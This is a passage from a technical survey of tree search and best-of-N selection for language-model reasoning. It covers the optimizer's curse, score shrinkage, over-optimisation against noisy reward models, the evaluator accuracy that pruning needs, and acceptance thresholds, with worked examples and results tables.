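| Deepest node | 30 is one step deeper than the rest | 30 |
| Separate final judge | A model compares the five answers | Depends on the judge |

If each node's score is the maximum of the leaf scores below it, choosing the highest-scored child at each step always leads to the highest-scored leaf. The mean of those leaf scores instead estimates how well the policy would do on average from the node, so it suits an agent that has to commit to one next step. According to *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025), Monte Carlo tree search ends by choosing the root's child with the highest estimated value.

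The mean undervalues a node that has only one good continuation, such as 4, 4 and 10 in the Game of 24. Some methods compromise, including MCTSr, which Wei and colleagues describe. Each node in its tree is a complete solution, and each child is a rewrite of its parent. MCTSr combines a solution's own value with the values of its rewrites.

A vote pools evidence from several leaves, but leaves of one tree are less independent than separately sampled chains. The three leaves under A share a first step, and if that step is wrong, all three may be wrong. The program also uses the scores to decide which branches to expand, so an answer can gain votes because its branch was expanded more often. Weighting the votes by score then counts the same scores twice.

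*MCTS-RAG* (2025), which combines tree search with document retrieval, groups answers by meaning and adds up the weights in each group, so that votes for the same answer count together even when the wording differs. A leaf's weight is the product of the scores along its path, which favours short paths. Four steps scored 0.9 each give a weight of 0.66, and eight give 0.43.

A final judge is a separate model call that compares the candidate answers. *SELT* (2025) groups the nodes by answer and has a model choose among one representative from each group. It then picks between that choice and the leaf with the best value. Because the judge runs only at the end of a search, a developer can use a stronger model for it than would be practical for scoring every node.

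### Crosswords that the search solved but did not return

The deepest-node rule makes sense when a deeper node is a more complete solution, as in a crossword, but it can pass over a better board that the search has already visited. In *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the search returned the deepest board it had reached, or the earliest one if several were equally deep, and solved 4 of the 20 puzzles. An oracle that knew the solutions and chose the best board among those visited solved 7.

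The search had therefore solved three more crosswords but returned a different board each time. The simple rule also produced a lower share of correct words (60%) than the oracle (67.5%). The tie-break may be part of the reason, because it favors a wrong board over a correct one that reaches the same depth later. Choosing by the evaluator's scores might not have helped, because GPT-4 has trouble with rare words.

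In the other 13 puzzles, the search never reached the solution, so no output rule could have returned it. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) proposes continuing from there by keeping the best initial candidate, using the faults the verifier found to write new candidates, and choosing again from the larger set.

### Comparing rules on the same answers

Wang and Xu (2025), in *ThoughtProbe*, applied several rules to the same trees. They trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activations to distinguish step-by-step reasoning from answers given without it. The classifier's score guided the search, and the researchers then tried different ways of choosing from the final answers. These are the results on GSM8K, in percent:

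| | Mistral-7B | Gemma2-2B | Phi-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer somewhere in the tree | 85.4 | 79.7 | 84.3 |
| Highest-scored leaf | 27.8 | 11.5 | 21.7 |
| Majority vote | 39.2 | 19.2 | 36.2 |
| Vote weighted by score | 38.2 | 20.6 | 37.4 |

The score guided the search well enough that most trees contained the right answer, but it was poor at picking that answer out. This is understandable, because the researchers trained it to detect reasoning, not correctness. The top row slightly overstates the search's performance because it counts right answers reached through faulty reasoning.

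The researchers repeated the comparison on three more sets of arithmetic problems. Across the 12 combinations of model and problem set, the highest-scored leaf always did worse than a majority vote. The weighted vote beat the majority vote in 11 of them, but only by 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points. A single overrated leaf can determine the output when the program takes the highest score, but in a vote it has to outweigh whole groups of leaves. All three models are small and old, and a score trained on outcomes should be a better guide. In the value-guided search described earlier, weighting the vote added 3.5 points.

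### The optimizer's curse

The highest score is also a poor estimate of the chosen leaf's quality. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for business decisions. Even if every estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, because overestimated options are more likely to be chosen.

Let Vᵢ be the score of leaf i and μᵢ its true value, and suppose that each score is right on average. Call the leaf with the highest score w and the leaf with the highest true value m. The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out, takes one line:

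V_w − μ_w ≥ V_m − μ_w ≥ V_m − μ_m

The left inequality holds because w has the highest score, and the right one holds because m has the highest true value. Which leaf is truly best does not depend on the scores, so V_m − μ_m averages zero. The winner's average overestimate is therefore at least zero, and it is positive unless the best leaf always has the highest score.

Suppose ten leaves all have a true value of 0.5, and their scores have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If F(v) is the chance that one score is below v, the chance that all ten are below v is F(v)¹⁰. This equals one half when F(v) is 0.933, which puts v 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The median winning score is therefore about 0.65, or 0.15 above the winner's true value. With a hundred leaves, F(v) has to be 0.993, which puts v nearly 2.5 standard deviations above the mean,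 so the median winning score is about 0.75, or 0.25 above the true value.

The overestimate shrinks when the leaves' true values differ. If three leaves have true values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 with the same noise, the best leaf gets the highest score 73% of the time, and that highest score is 0.054 too high on average. With true values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, these figures are 92% and 0.021. They follow from a table that Smith and Winkler (2007) published to correct an error in their simulation. The original table gave less than half the correct overestimate in both cases.

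Errors that the leaves share also reduce the effect. If the evaluator overrates every leaf by the same amount, the error does not change which leaf wins. However, the winner's score is still too high, and comparing the leaves will not reveal this.

### Correcting the winner's score

The correction combines each score with what the program knows about leaves in general. Suppose true values are normally distributed around a mean m with standard deviation τ, and the scoring noise has standard deviation σ. The best estimate of a leaf's true value is then

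estimate = m + k × (score − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

In the example with equal leaves, τ is zero, so k is zero and every estimate is 0.5, which is correct. If τ and σ are both 0.1, k is 0.5 and a leaf scored 0.65 has an estimate of 0.575.

A developer can measure σ by scoring the same nodes several times. Subtracting σ² from the variance of the scores across leaves then gives roughly τ². The mean should come from the same problem or similar ones. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) found that the median reward varied widely across 100 prompts, even with the same language model and scorer.

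If every leaf has the same m, τ and σ, the correction doesn't change their ranking. The ranking can change when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose m is 0.5 and τ is 0.1. One leaf scores 0.80 on a single judgement with noise σ of 0.2, and another averages 0.70 over 16 such judgements, which reduces σ to 0.05. The first leaf has a k of 0.2 and an estimate of 0.56. The second has a k of 0.8 and an estimate of 0.66, so it ranks higher.

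The result of a weighted vote can change even if all scores are equally noisy. In the small tree above, the mean score is 0.5. With k at 0.5, the three leaves for 12 have estimates of 0.40, 0.375 and 0.35, which total 1.125. The estimates for the two leaves for 21 total 1.025, so the vote switches from 21 to 12. The closer k is to zero, the more a weighted vote resembles a majority vote.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows that the corrected winner is not overestimated on average, and that choosing by corrected scores works at least as well as choosing by raw scores. Both guarantees assume that the program has the right distribution of true values. To make the correction less sensitive to this assumption, Mudd et al. (2025) give each online experiment its own amount of shrinkage.

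Correcting for inflation in the winning score does not help to separate nearly equal leaves. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applied such a correction to language-model leaderboards and reduced the inflation, but near-tied models remained hard to rank.

Scoring the winner again requires no assumed distribution. If the new score has independent noise, it is right on average, because the program did not use it to choose the winner. In the example with ten equal leaves, the new score would average 0.5 instead of 0.65. The difference matters most when the program compares the score with an acceptance threshold. But the same evaluator will repeat any consistent mistake, such as overrating confident prose, so a different evaluator is safer.

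### When more candidates make the result worse

If all scores are equally noisy, adding candidates inflates the winning score but does not make the expected result worse, because a higher score still indicates a higher expected true value. But real scorers can be least reliable at the top of their range. Choosing from more candidates then favours responses that the scorer overrates, and true quality can fall while the scores keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

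Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) constructed a simple case in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* by generating 60,000 responses to one prompt and scoring them with a reward model. They treated the scores as correct except at the top of the range, where they made the true reward fall as the score rose.

Suppose the scores are wrong for the highest-scoring 5% of responses. Best-of-N returns one of these responses whenever it samples one, which happens 40% of the time with ten samples and 92% of the time with 50. With about 50 samples, a selection rule that favored high scores less strongly, and was tuned on the true rewards, achieved an expected true reward 10% higher than best-of-N.

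Because the researchers built in the error, the experiment shows what a flawed scorer can do but not how common such flaws are. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, whose scores they treated as the true reward. Each small model scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the true reward again rose and then fell as the number of candidates increased.

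Beam search makes such a selection at every step. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, compared two scorers on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One scorer was the model's own confidence in its text, and the other was the process reward model from *Math-Shepherd*. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a single sample per step to a beam of four, which chooses from 16 candidates:

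| Scorer | Qwen | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | +0.1 | −5.4 | −3.9 |
| Process reward model | +3.4 | +6.2 | +8.9 |

The researchers explain the losses by the optimizer's curse. They assume one correct candidate among n, with a quality advantage of Δ over the others, and calculate the largest useful number of candidates as

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

This gives about 16 candidates if Δ is 2.33 times the noise, and fewer than three if the two are equal. Beyond this number, the best wrong candidate outscores the correct one on average. But the correct candidate is still chosen more often than in a random draw, so noise alone does not make selection worse than no selection. The losses may be partly due to chance, since the standard errors at a beam width of four were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. If they are real, the models probably assigned higher confidence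 to certain kinds of wrong step.

A developer can look for near-random selection without knowing the right answers by comparing the scores of the top two candidates. In one set of biology questions, these scores differed by less than 0.1 on the confidence scale in 44% of 2,770 selections, which suggests that the program was choosing almost at random in those cases.

### Guarding against over-optimisation

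The simplest guard is to use fewer candidates. If the true reward rises and then falls as the score increases, best-of-N has a single best value of N, which a developer can find by trying several values on problems with known answers. Khalaf and colleagues automate this search with HedgeTune, which needs a sample of responses with both scores and true rewards. With their small reward models, tuning N was enough to avoid the decline in true reward.

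Soft best-of-N keeps all the candidates but relies less on the highest score. It draws the output at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores sᵢ:

P(i) = exp(λsᵢ) / Σ exp(λsⱼ)

At λ = 0, every leaf is equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. In the small tree with λ = 5, the program would return 18 about 50% of the time and 15 about 18% of the time. The right λ depends on the scorer, and HedgeTune can find it too. If higher scores correspond to lower true rewards throughout, the best λ is 0, which means picking at random.

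Soft selection gives limited protection. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots from images and instructions. As N grew, ordinary best-of-N increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too high. A moderate setting of the soft rule improved outcomes, but no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of error.

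Another approach is to distrust responses that differ from the scorer's training data. A method from 2025 keeps the selected responses close to that data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calls this method too conservative in practice because it also rejects better responses that are only slightly unusual.

If the errors are mostly random, the program can measure each candidate several times and average the results. Averaging m independent measurements divides the noise by √m, which makes the selection more reliable without adding candidates. In *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (2026), more measurements per candidate improved results in six of seven settings. Errors that a scorer repeats every time require a better scorer or an independent judge.

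## How accurate the values must be

Best-of-N uses its evaluator once, to choose among finished answers, while tree search uses it at every level and usually cannot recover a path it has pruned. An evaluator that is good enough for best-of-N may therefore be too unreliable for tree search. A fair comparison gives both methods the same generator and evaluator, and ideally the same amount of computation. In several such comparisons since 2024, tree search has only matched best-of-N or done worse.

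### Evaluators of controlled accuracy

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measured how good the evaluator has to be. The generator, CodeLlama-13B, turned English questions into database queries and wrote short Python programs to solve GSM8K problems. In reranking, the simpler method, the generator wrote five complete programs and the evaluator chose one (best-of-N with N = 5). In tree search, each step was one clause of a query or one line of Python. The generator completed the program from each step, and the step's score was the best score among those completions.

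The researchers first used a simulated evaluator that had access to the correct answers. It returned the true score with a set probability and otherwise reversed it, so that 0.9 became 0.1. When this probability was 80% or lower, tree search consistently did worse than reranking. Its results rose sharply at 90%, where it began to overtake the other methods. With a perfect evaluator, the percentages of correct answers were:

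| Task | Reranking | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Spider (database queries) | 71.0 | 76.2 |
| Bird (harder database queries) | 27.0 | 29.3 |
| GSM8K | 64.1 | 73.0 |

Only the difference on Spider was statistically significant. The GSM8K figure for tree search comes from just 100 problems because the search was slow. Even a perfect evaluator cannot help if the generator never reaches a solution, as in the web tasks where search failed more than half the time even with the true reward.

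When CodeLlama-13B judged its own programs on Bird, reranking took about 17 seconds per question and tree search took about 296. Across the experiments, tree search was at least 10 to 20 times slower than reranking, mainly because the generator had to complete many unfinished programs. Scoring unfinished programs directly would have been faster, but the models had trouble doing so in preliminary tests.

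The real evaluators were mostly below the required accuracy. Given one correct and one incorrect program, GPT-4-Turbo scored the correct one higher 76.5% of the time on Spider, 76.2% on Bird and 93.8% on GSM8K. CodeLlama-13B did so 58.2%, 49.4% and 62.2% of the time, respectively. GPT-4-Turbo might therefore have been accurate enough for search on GSM8K, but the researchers considered it too expensive for the full experiment. With the evaluators they used instead, tree search never significantly outperformed reranking.

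They also examined 28 Spider questions that, with their strongest evaluator, reranking answered correctly and tree search did not. In 17 cases, the evaluator had scored a wrong program above a correct one. In the other 11, the search ended before it found a correct program.

### How pruning errors compound

A search can succeed only if it keeps at least one valid path, meaning one that can still lead to a correct answer, at every level. If it does so with probability r at each of L levels, independently, the chance that a valid path survives to the end is

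P(survival) = r^L

With r = 0.95 and ten levels, this is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

The value of r depends on the evaluator and on how much the program prunes. Suppose that each level has eight candidates, only one of which is valid, and that the program keeps the best four. Suppose also that the scores have independent, normally distributed noise. The table shows how often the valid path survives, given how often the evaluator ranks a valid candidate above an invalid one:

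| Accuracy on a pair | Survives one level | Survives ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | 22% |
| 90% | 95% | 60% |
| 95% | 98% | 84% |

Raising pairwise accuracy from 80% to 90% nearly triples the chance that the valid path remains in the search after ten levels. If the program kept only the highest-rated candidate at each level, then at 90% accuracy the valid path would remain after one level 65% of the time, and after ten levels only about 1% of the time.

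Whether 60% is good depends on how often whole answers are right. If each whole answer has a 10% chance of being right, at least one of eight is right 57% of the time, and a ten-level search needs an r of about 0.95 to match that. If the chance is 1%, at least one of eight is right only 8% of the time, and an r of 0.77 is enough. If the chance is 30%, the search needs an r above 0.99. Search therefore has the most to offer on hard problems, as long as the evaluator remains reliable on them. The survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites observations that tree search often spends too much computation on simple questions with clear answers.

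Many steps are easy to judge, so a ten-step solution may contain only two or three points where the program is likely to prune every valid path. But real errors are not independent, and an evaluator that overrates a mistaken approach will probably keep overrating it at later levels.

### A lead that disappears with more samples

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that evaluators became less reliable on the hard problems where search should help most. They used two 7B generators on GSM8K and MATH, and guided a beam search with either an outcome-trained value model or a process reward model. They compared the beam search's completed paths with an equal number of independent samples.

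On GSM8K, search guided by the process reward model beat repeated sampling by over 20 percentage points with a single path, but it had fallen behind by 16 paths and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search guided by the value model at four paths and led by about 20 points at 32. Its lead on MATH was larger against search guided by the process reward model, at nearly 30 points, although noisy training labels may have weakened that model.

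The deficit was larger on harder problems. With DeepSeekMath-7B and the value model, search at 32 paths trailed by 3.1 points on the easiest level of MATH and 23.9 on the hardest. When the researchers left the hardest level out of the training data, the deficit on that level grew to 32.8 points.

These comparisons count finished paths rather than computation. The search generated eight candidate steps for every path it kept, so it used several times as much computation as sampling. With equal computation, repeated sampling would have a larger lead. The comparisons also overstate the search's early lead, because a one-path search should be compared with the best of about eight samples rather than with a single sample.

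Yu and colleagues report coverage, the share of problems for which at least one path is correct. If 31 of 32 samples agree on a wrong answer and the last is right, coverage counts the problem as solved, although a majority vote would return the wrong answer. This favours repeated sampling, because it produces varied answers and coverage does not require choosing among them. Coverage equals accuracy only when something, such as a proof checker, can recognise a correct answer. For other tasks it is an upper limit on accuracy, so the experiment does not show which method would have returned more correct answers.

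The researchers examined why a beam search that kept eight of 64 candidates at each step sometimes failed. In 77% to 89% of failures, depending on the model and problem set, the candidates included valid paths but the search dropped them all. The other failures occurred because the generator produced no valid path at some step.

The researchers counted a path as valid if at least one of its four completions on GSM8K, or 16 on MATH, was correct. Like the hard rollout labels described earlier, this test overrates poor paths, so a good evaluator would also have ranked some of the dropped paths low.

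### Scores that are less reliable early on

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared methods by the accuracy of the answer they returned. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the generator and a process reward model of the same size from the same family. The "23 mathematical problems" in their summary are sets of problems, from grade-school exercises to the AIME, an American high-school competition. The table gives average accuracy across the sets and the total number of tokens generated:

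| Method | Accuracy | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 8 answers | 71.4% | 82 |
| Best of 8, by final score | 72.7% | 82 |
| Beam search, keeping 4 of 24 | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

Beam search used about 2.5 times as many tokens as best-of-8, and Monte Carlo tree search used about 11 times as many, but neither performed significantly better or worse than best-of-8. Best-first search did badly because it reached a final answer only about half the time.

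One very bad result lowers the average for Monte Carlo tree search. On a set of science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it scored 31.7%, while best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without this set, its average would be 73.0%, slightly above the 72.6% for best-of-8. It also solved 15 of the 60 AIME problems, while best-of-8 solved nine. Search may therefore have helped on the hardest problems, but it used 11 times as many tokens, enough for best-of-N to generate about 87 answers.

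The researchers then measured how closely the scores correlated with whether the final answer was correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. A search has to rely on the less accurate early scores, whereas best-of-N can ignore them. The developers had trained the evaluator on GSM8K and MATH, and the correlation was also lower on problem sets unlike these.

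Some of this decline is unavoidable because the outcome is less certain early in a solution. Even a perfect estimate of 0.5 is followed by failure half the time. But the early scores were also poor guides in practice. A greedy search that chose the best of 20 next steps did no better than one that chose the best of six.

### How current models judge partial work

The evaluators in these experiments are old or small. Newer models judge steps much better, although their accuracy depends heavily on the material.

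Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had experts label 1,860 steps in solutions that leading models wrote to recent olympiad-level problems. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, did the same for 8,509 steps taken by agents using tools. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked 200 solutions to easier mathematics problems. It identified the first incorrect step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and correctly judged 97 of 100 sound ones to be free of errors, an average of 91%.

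| Evaluator | Material | Steps judged correctly | First error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Olympiad-level mathematics | 86.5% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | Agents' use of tools | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Agents' use of tools | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Easier mathematics | – | 91% |

(The mathematics figures average the accuracy on correct and incorrect cases. For agents, the evaluator had to choose among correct, neutral and incorrect, and even human annotators agreed on only 89.1% of steps.)

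Pandit and colleagues found that weaker evaluators marked nearly every step as correct, which gives a search little basis for pruning. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model scored 78.3 out of 100 for locating errors on an older, easier test and 37.3 on the olympiad solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model that Cinquin and colleagues used scored 32.5, while GPT-5 scored 69.7. Fan and colleagues also found a bias towards marking steps as correct in the two evaluators they examined closely, especially for exploratory steps whose usefulness became clear only later.

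These results are not directly comparable with the 90% threshold. Chen and colleagues measured how well an evaluator distinguishes good programs from bad ones, whereas the newer tests measure how well it judges whether a given step is correct, and a correct step may still not lead to a solution. The newer evaluators were also given finished attempts, which include the consequences of each step, whereas an evaluator used during a search must judge a step before those consequences exist.

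Published accuracy figures for agents may also overstate how useful their value estimates are to a tree search. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7B agent to state at each step how likely it was to succeed. Across three simulated environments, the AUROC of these estimates rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85, but a formula that used only the step number and output length did better in two of the three. In live tests, the agent learned to recognise tasks it would fail, but was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A tree search needs the second ability because all its nodes belong to one task.

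### Training the evaluator for its generator

The most direct remedy is a better evaluator. In the value-guided search described earlier, Wang and colleagues trained a value model on the generator's own kind of reasoning. They also ran the same search with three other evaluators, and in each case compared it with a weighted vote over whole solutions at the same budget of 256:

| Evaluator | Weighted vote | Search, then weighted vote |
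|---|---|---|
| Value model for this generator | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Ranking model trained on the same data | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| *Math-Shepherd* process reward model | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5 process reward model | 39.8% | 40.2% |

Cinquin and colleagues used the last evaluator, and search gained almost nothing from it in either experiment. Search gained about two points with the two models trained for this generator, even though they were much smaller. Wang and colleagues suspect that the older evaluators had not seen enough long reasoning of this kind. Search also shortened the solutions by about 12% on average.

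The benefit of search also depended on the final selection rule. It disappeared when the program returned the single highest-scored solution instead of taking a weighted vote, probably because of the optimizer's curse.

Tree search can perform worse than no tree search when its value estimates aren't useful. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) reports this result for the search method BAVT with its step values removed.

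### Pruning less often and less severely

The value-guided search also relied less on its evaluator. Its blocks were long, so a typical solution of about 11,200 tokens went through only about three rounds of selection, and each round kept half the candidates. The beam search in Cinquin and colleagues' experiment kept one candidate in six at each of about nine steps, and the beam search in Yu and colleagues' experiment kept one in eight. If a valid path survives each round with probability 0.95, it survives three rounds 86% of the time.

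A wider beam tolerates more error in the value estimates but takes more compute. Yu and colleagues found that keeping more candidates narrowed the gap between their evaluators and a perfect one, but a substantial gap remained even with 16 candidates. Generating more candidates while keeping the beam width fixed did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse, because the additions included more wrong candidates that could outscore valid ones.

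Running several separate searches is another way to keep alternatives available, because a bad early choice in one tree does not affect the others. Wang and colleagues found that, at higher budgets, this worked better than one large search.

Discarding nodes because they look alike carries a similar risk to pruning by score. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila and Maurya, 2026) tested a tree search that merges nodes with similar meanings. The search found candidate solutions efficiently, but it permanently discarded so many unexplored paths that it could run out of nodes to expand, at which point a larger budget made no difference.

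### Relying less on early scores

A program can also rely less on uncertain scores. Yu and colleagues applied the soft selection rule described earlier to each pruning step. On every problem set, this kept a valid path more often than always taking the highest scores, by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. The gains were largest on problems that were harder than the training data or different from it, where the original ranking was least reliable.

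The researchers also tried completing each candidate once and scoring the finished solution. Using only that score worked better than combining it with the score of the partial solution, and improved selection by 1.7 to 6.0 points. This is consistent with the finding that scores are more reliable near the end, but each completion requires extra computation. They measured the effect of both changes on individual selections, not on final accuracy.

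In a follow-up, *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (2025), the same researchers trained the value model to estimate its own uncertainty and used this estimate when selecting candidates. With 16 samples on GSM8K, coverage rose from 85.8% to 90.5%. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, by Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), gives a theoretical reason to expect such gains. In their model, regret (the accumulated loss from not making the best choices) grows in proportion to the number of choices in ordinary search, but can grow more slowly when the search accounts for uncertainty.

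Another approach is to collect more evidence before dropping a candidate. Sequential halving divides part of the budget equally among the candidates, drops the worse half, and repeats this with the survivors, so the stronger candidates receive more of the budget. Ugadiarov and colleagues used it in the Monte Carlo tree search that, as described earlier, beat best-of-32 on GSM8K with fewer tokens. The search's accuracy on that benchmark kept improving as the token budget grew.

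Backtracking can correct early mistakes if the program has not discarded the alternatives. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, analysed a method that moves up and down the tree at random. From a node s, the weights of the possible moves are

weight of a next step a = π(a | s) × V(s, a)

weight of going back = V(s)

Here V(s, a) is the estimated value of the node that a leads to. Suppose a node has an estimated value of 0.4, and its two equally likely next steps lead to nodes estimated at 0.1 and 0.2. The steps have weights of 0.05 and 0.10, and going back has a weight of 0.40, so the program goes back 73% of the time. The low estimates for the next steps show that the first estimate was too high.

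The researchers compared this with a program that uses the same estimates but only moves forward. In one of their examples, the evaluator overrates certain paths by a small fraction ε. The bias in the forward-only program's output grows in proportion to ε√H, where H is the number of steps, until it becomes severe. With backtracking, the bias does not grow with H, as long as every estimate is within a constant factor of the true value and the program can score finished answers exactly.

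This protection takes a lot of computation. If the estimates are consistent with each other, half of all moves go backwards, and the total work grows at least as fast as the square of the number of steps. The experiments with language models covered only small tasks, such as completing sequences of brackets and writing test cases for a simple Python function.

### Exact checkers

For some tasks, an exact check can replace part of the evaluator's judgement. Chen and colleagues examined 50 pairs of database queries that CodeLlama-13B had ranked wrongly and found that in half of them it had preferred a query that could not run. They therefore scored any program that failed to run as zero and showed the evaluator the results of the others. CodeLlama-13B's accuracy on pairs from Bird rose from 49.4% to 79.6%. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 89.2%, and tree search with GPT-3.5 took about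 a third less time because it could drop faulty programs early.

Better evaluation helped reranking too. With the strongest evaluator and both kinds of feedback, reranking answered 70.3% of the Spider questions correctly, compared with 67.5% for tree search. Running a query shows whether it runs without errors and what it returns, but not whether it answers the question.

A check that recognises correct finished answers helps repeated sampling as well as tree search, because the program can sample until an answer passes. Tree search has an advantage only if the feedback also helps it choose what to do next. A proof assistant, for example, can confirm that each step of a formal proof is valid and list what remains to be proved, but the search still needs a value estimate to pick the valid step most likely to lead to a proof.

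*Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes this kind of search as particularly effective where objective feedback is available. *Wider or Deeper?* (2025) uses such feedback to decide at each node whether to generate a new answer or refine an existing one. If refining does not help, the program can go back to generating new answers, so it does not have to commit to a tree in advance.

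The coding search described earlier is a recent example from software repair. Guided by a test that reproduces the reported bug, it solved more problems than eight samples did, in about half as many steps.

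## Stopping when a value passes a threshold

A program that scores nodes as it searches does not have to spend its whole budget. It can stop at the first node that is good enough. Let U(s) be the estimated utility of node s, which is usually its value estimate, and let θ be the acceptance threshold. For each new node, the program does the following:

1. It scores the node.
2. If U(s) ≥ θ, it stops and uses that node.
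3. If the budget has run out, it stops and uses the highest-scored node it has found.
4. Otherwise, it continues the search.

If the accepted node is a finished answer, the program returns it. If it is a partial plan, the agent carries it out and continues from there. If the scores are calibrated, a node that passes a threshold of 0.8 has at least an 80% chance of being right, or of leading to success if it is a partial plan.

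Herbert Simon described this kind of decision in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Someone selling a house cannot compare every offer that might arrive, so they set an acceptable price and sell once an offer reaches it. Simon soon named this satisficing, in contrast to maximising, which requires comparing every option. In his account, the standard rises when acceptable options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, whereas most search programs keep the threshold θ fixed.

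If the evaluator can only pass or reject a candidate, stopping at the first pass does not lower the expected success rate, because the evaluator cannot rank the candidates that pass. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) simulated this for competition programming problems, using measured rates at which correct and incorrect programs pass the public tests. Stopping at the first program that passed used 5% to 25% less of the budget than generating all the programs and choosing at random among those that passed. At the largest budget, the success rates were 15.2% and 15.3%, respectively. If the evaluator gives graded scores, a search that stops at a node scoring 0.81 might miss a later node that would score 0.95.

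### Thresholds with other effects

Several search methods use thresholds that do not end the search. Depth-first Tree of Thoughts, for example, uses its pruning threshold only to decide when to abandon a branch. In Yao and colleagues' crossword experiments, an abandoned branch sometimes contained the solution.

In BAVT, the method from *Spend Less, Reason Better*, a high score ends one path while the search goes on. The language model scores its own steps. The question starts with 1 point out of 10, and after each step the model adds or subtracts up to 4 points, depending on how much the step contributed. When a path's total divided by 10 reaches 0.8, the program tells the model to answer. The program then explores other paths until it runs out of tool calls or tokens, and returns the answer with the highest value. Ending a path too early therefore does limited harm if a better answer appears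 later.

The paper proves that, with a large enough budget, some path will reach the threshold with high probability. The proof assumes that on at least one path, every step raises the score by some minimum amount. It guarantees that the search produces an answer, but not that the answer is correct.

In the web search by Koh and colleagues, a score that reaches the threshold ends the whole search. The best page in the run described earlier scored 0.68, and only a score of 1.0 would have ended that search before the budget ran out.

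A program can also stop because of a lack of improvement. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, used two thresholds to decide when to interrupt a single chain of reasoning. The upper one is an acceptance threshold on the model's confidence in its current answer. The lower one rises as the chain gets longer, and the program gives up on the question if confidence does not keep pace:

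lower threshold = l + (u − l) / (1 + exp(−c(w − kB)))

Here w is the number of tokens used, B is the token budget, l and u are the threshold's lower and upper limits, c sets how steeply the threshold rises, and k sets where in the budget its midpoint falls. With l = 0, u = 0.9 and k = 0.5, the model needs a confidence of 0.45 when it has used half the budget.

The researchers tested this on mixtures of problems that the model could and could not solve within its full budget. When three-quarters of the problems were solvable, the upper threshold alone provided most of the savings. When half or more were unsolvable, many chains never reached that threshold and used the whole budget. Adding the lower threshold then saved tokens at similar accuracy. A tree search that has only an acceptance threshold should also tend to use its whole budget on tasks it cannot solve.

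*VERITAS* (2026), a system for writing formal proofs, uses a threshold to set its search budget. It first samples several complete proofs and tests them with the proof checker Lean. If they all fail, a language model estimates the probability that a tree search will succeed, and theorems with estimates below a threshold get a smaller budget. Because Lean checks whether a proof is valid, the system needs no threshold for accepting one.

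### A loose threshold and a strict one

A stricter acceptance threshold lets through fewer nodes that don't solve the task, but it also rejects more goals, the nodes that do. In an invented example, 5% of the nodes a search examines are goals and the budget is 20 nodes. A loose threshold accepts 90% of goals and 5% of other nodes, while a strict one accepts 60% of goals and 0.5% of other nodes.

Let p be the share of nodes that are goals, t the share of goals that pass, and f the share of other nodes that pass. If the nodes are independent, then for a budget of N nodes:

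chance that a node passes: q = tp + f(1 − p)

chance of stopping at an accepted node: 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

average number of nodes examined: [1 − (1 − q)ᴺ] / q

chance that an accepted node is a goal: tp / q

For the loose threshold, q is 0.045 + 0.0475 = 0.0925. The chance that a run ends in a correct acceptance is the product of the second and fourth quantities. Iyengar derives this formula for independent samples.

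| | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that accept a node | 86% | 51% |
| Nodes examined, on average | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| Acceptances that are correct | 49% | 86% |
| Runs that end in a correct acceptance | 42% | 44% |
| Runs that end in a false acceptance | 44% | 7% |
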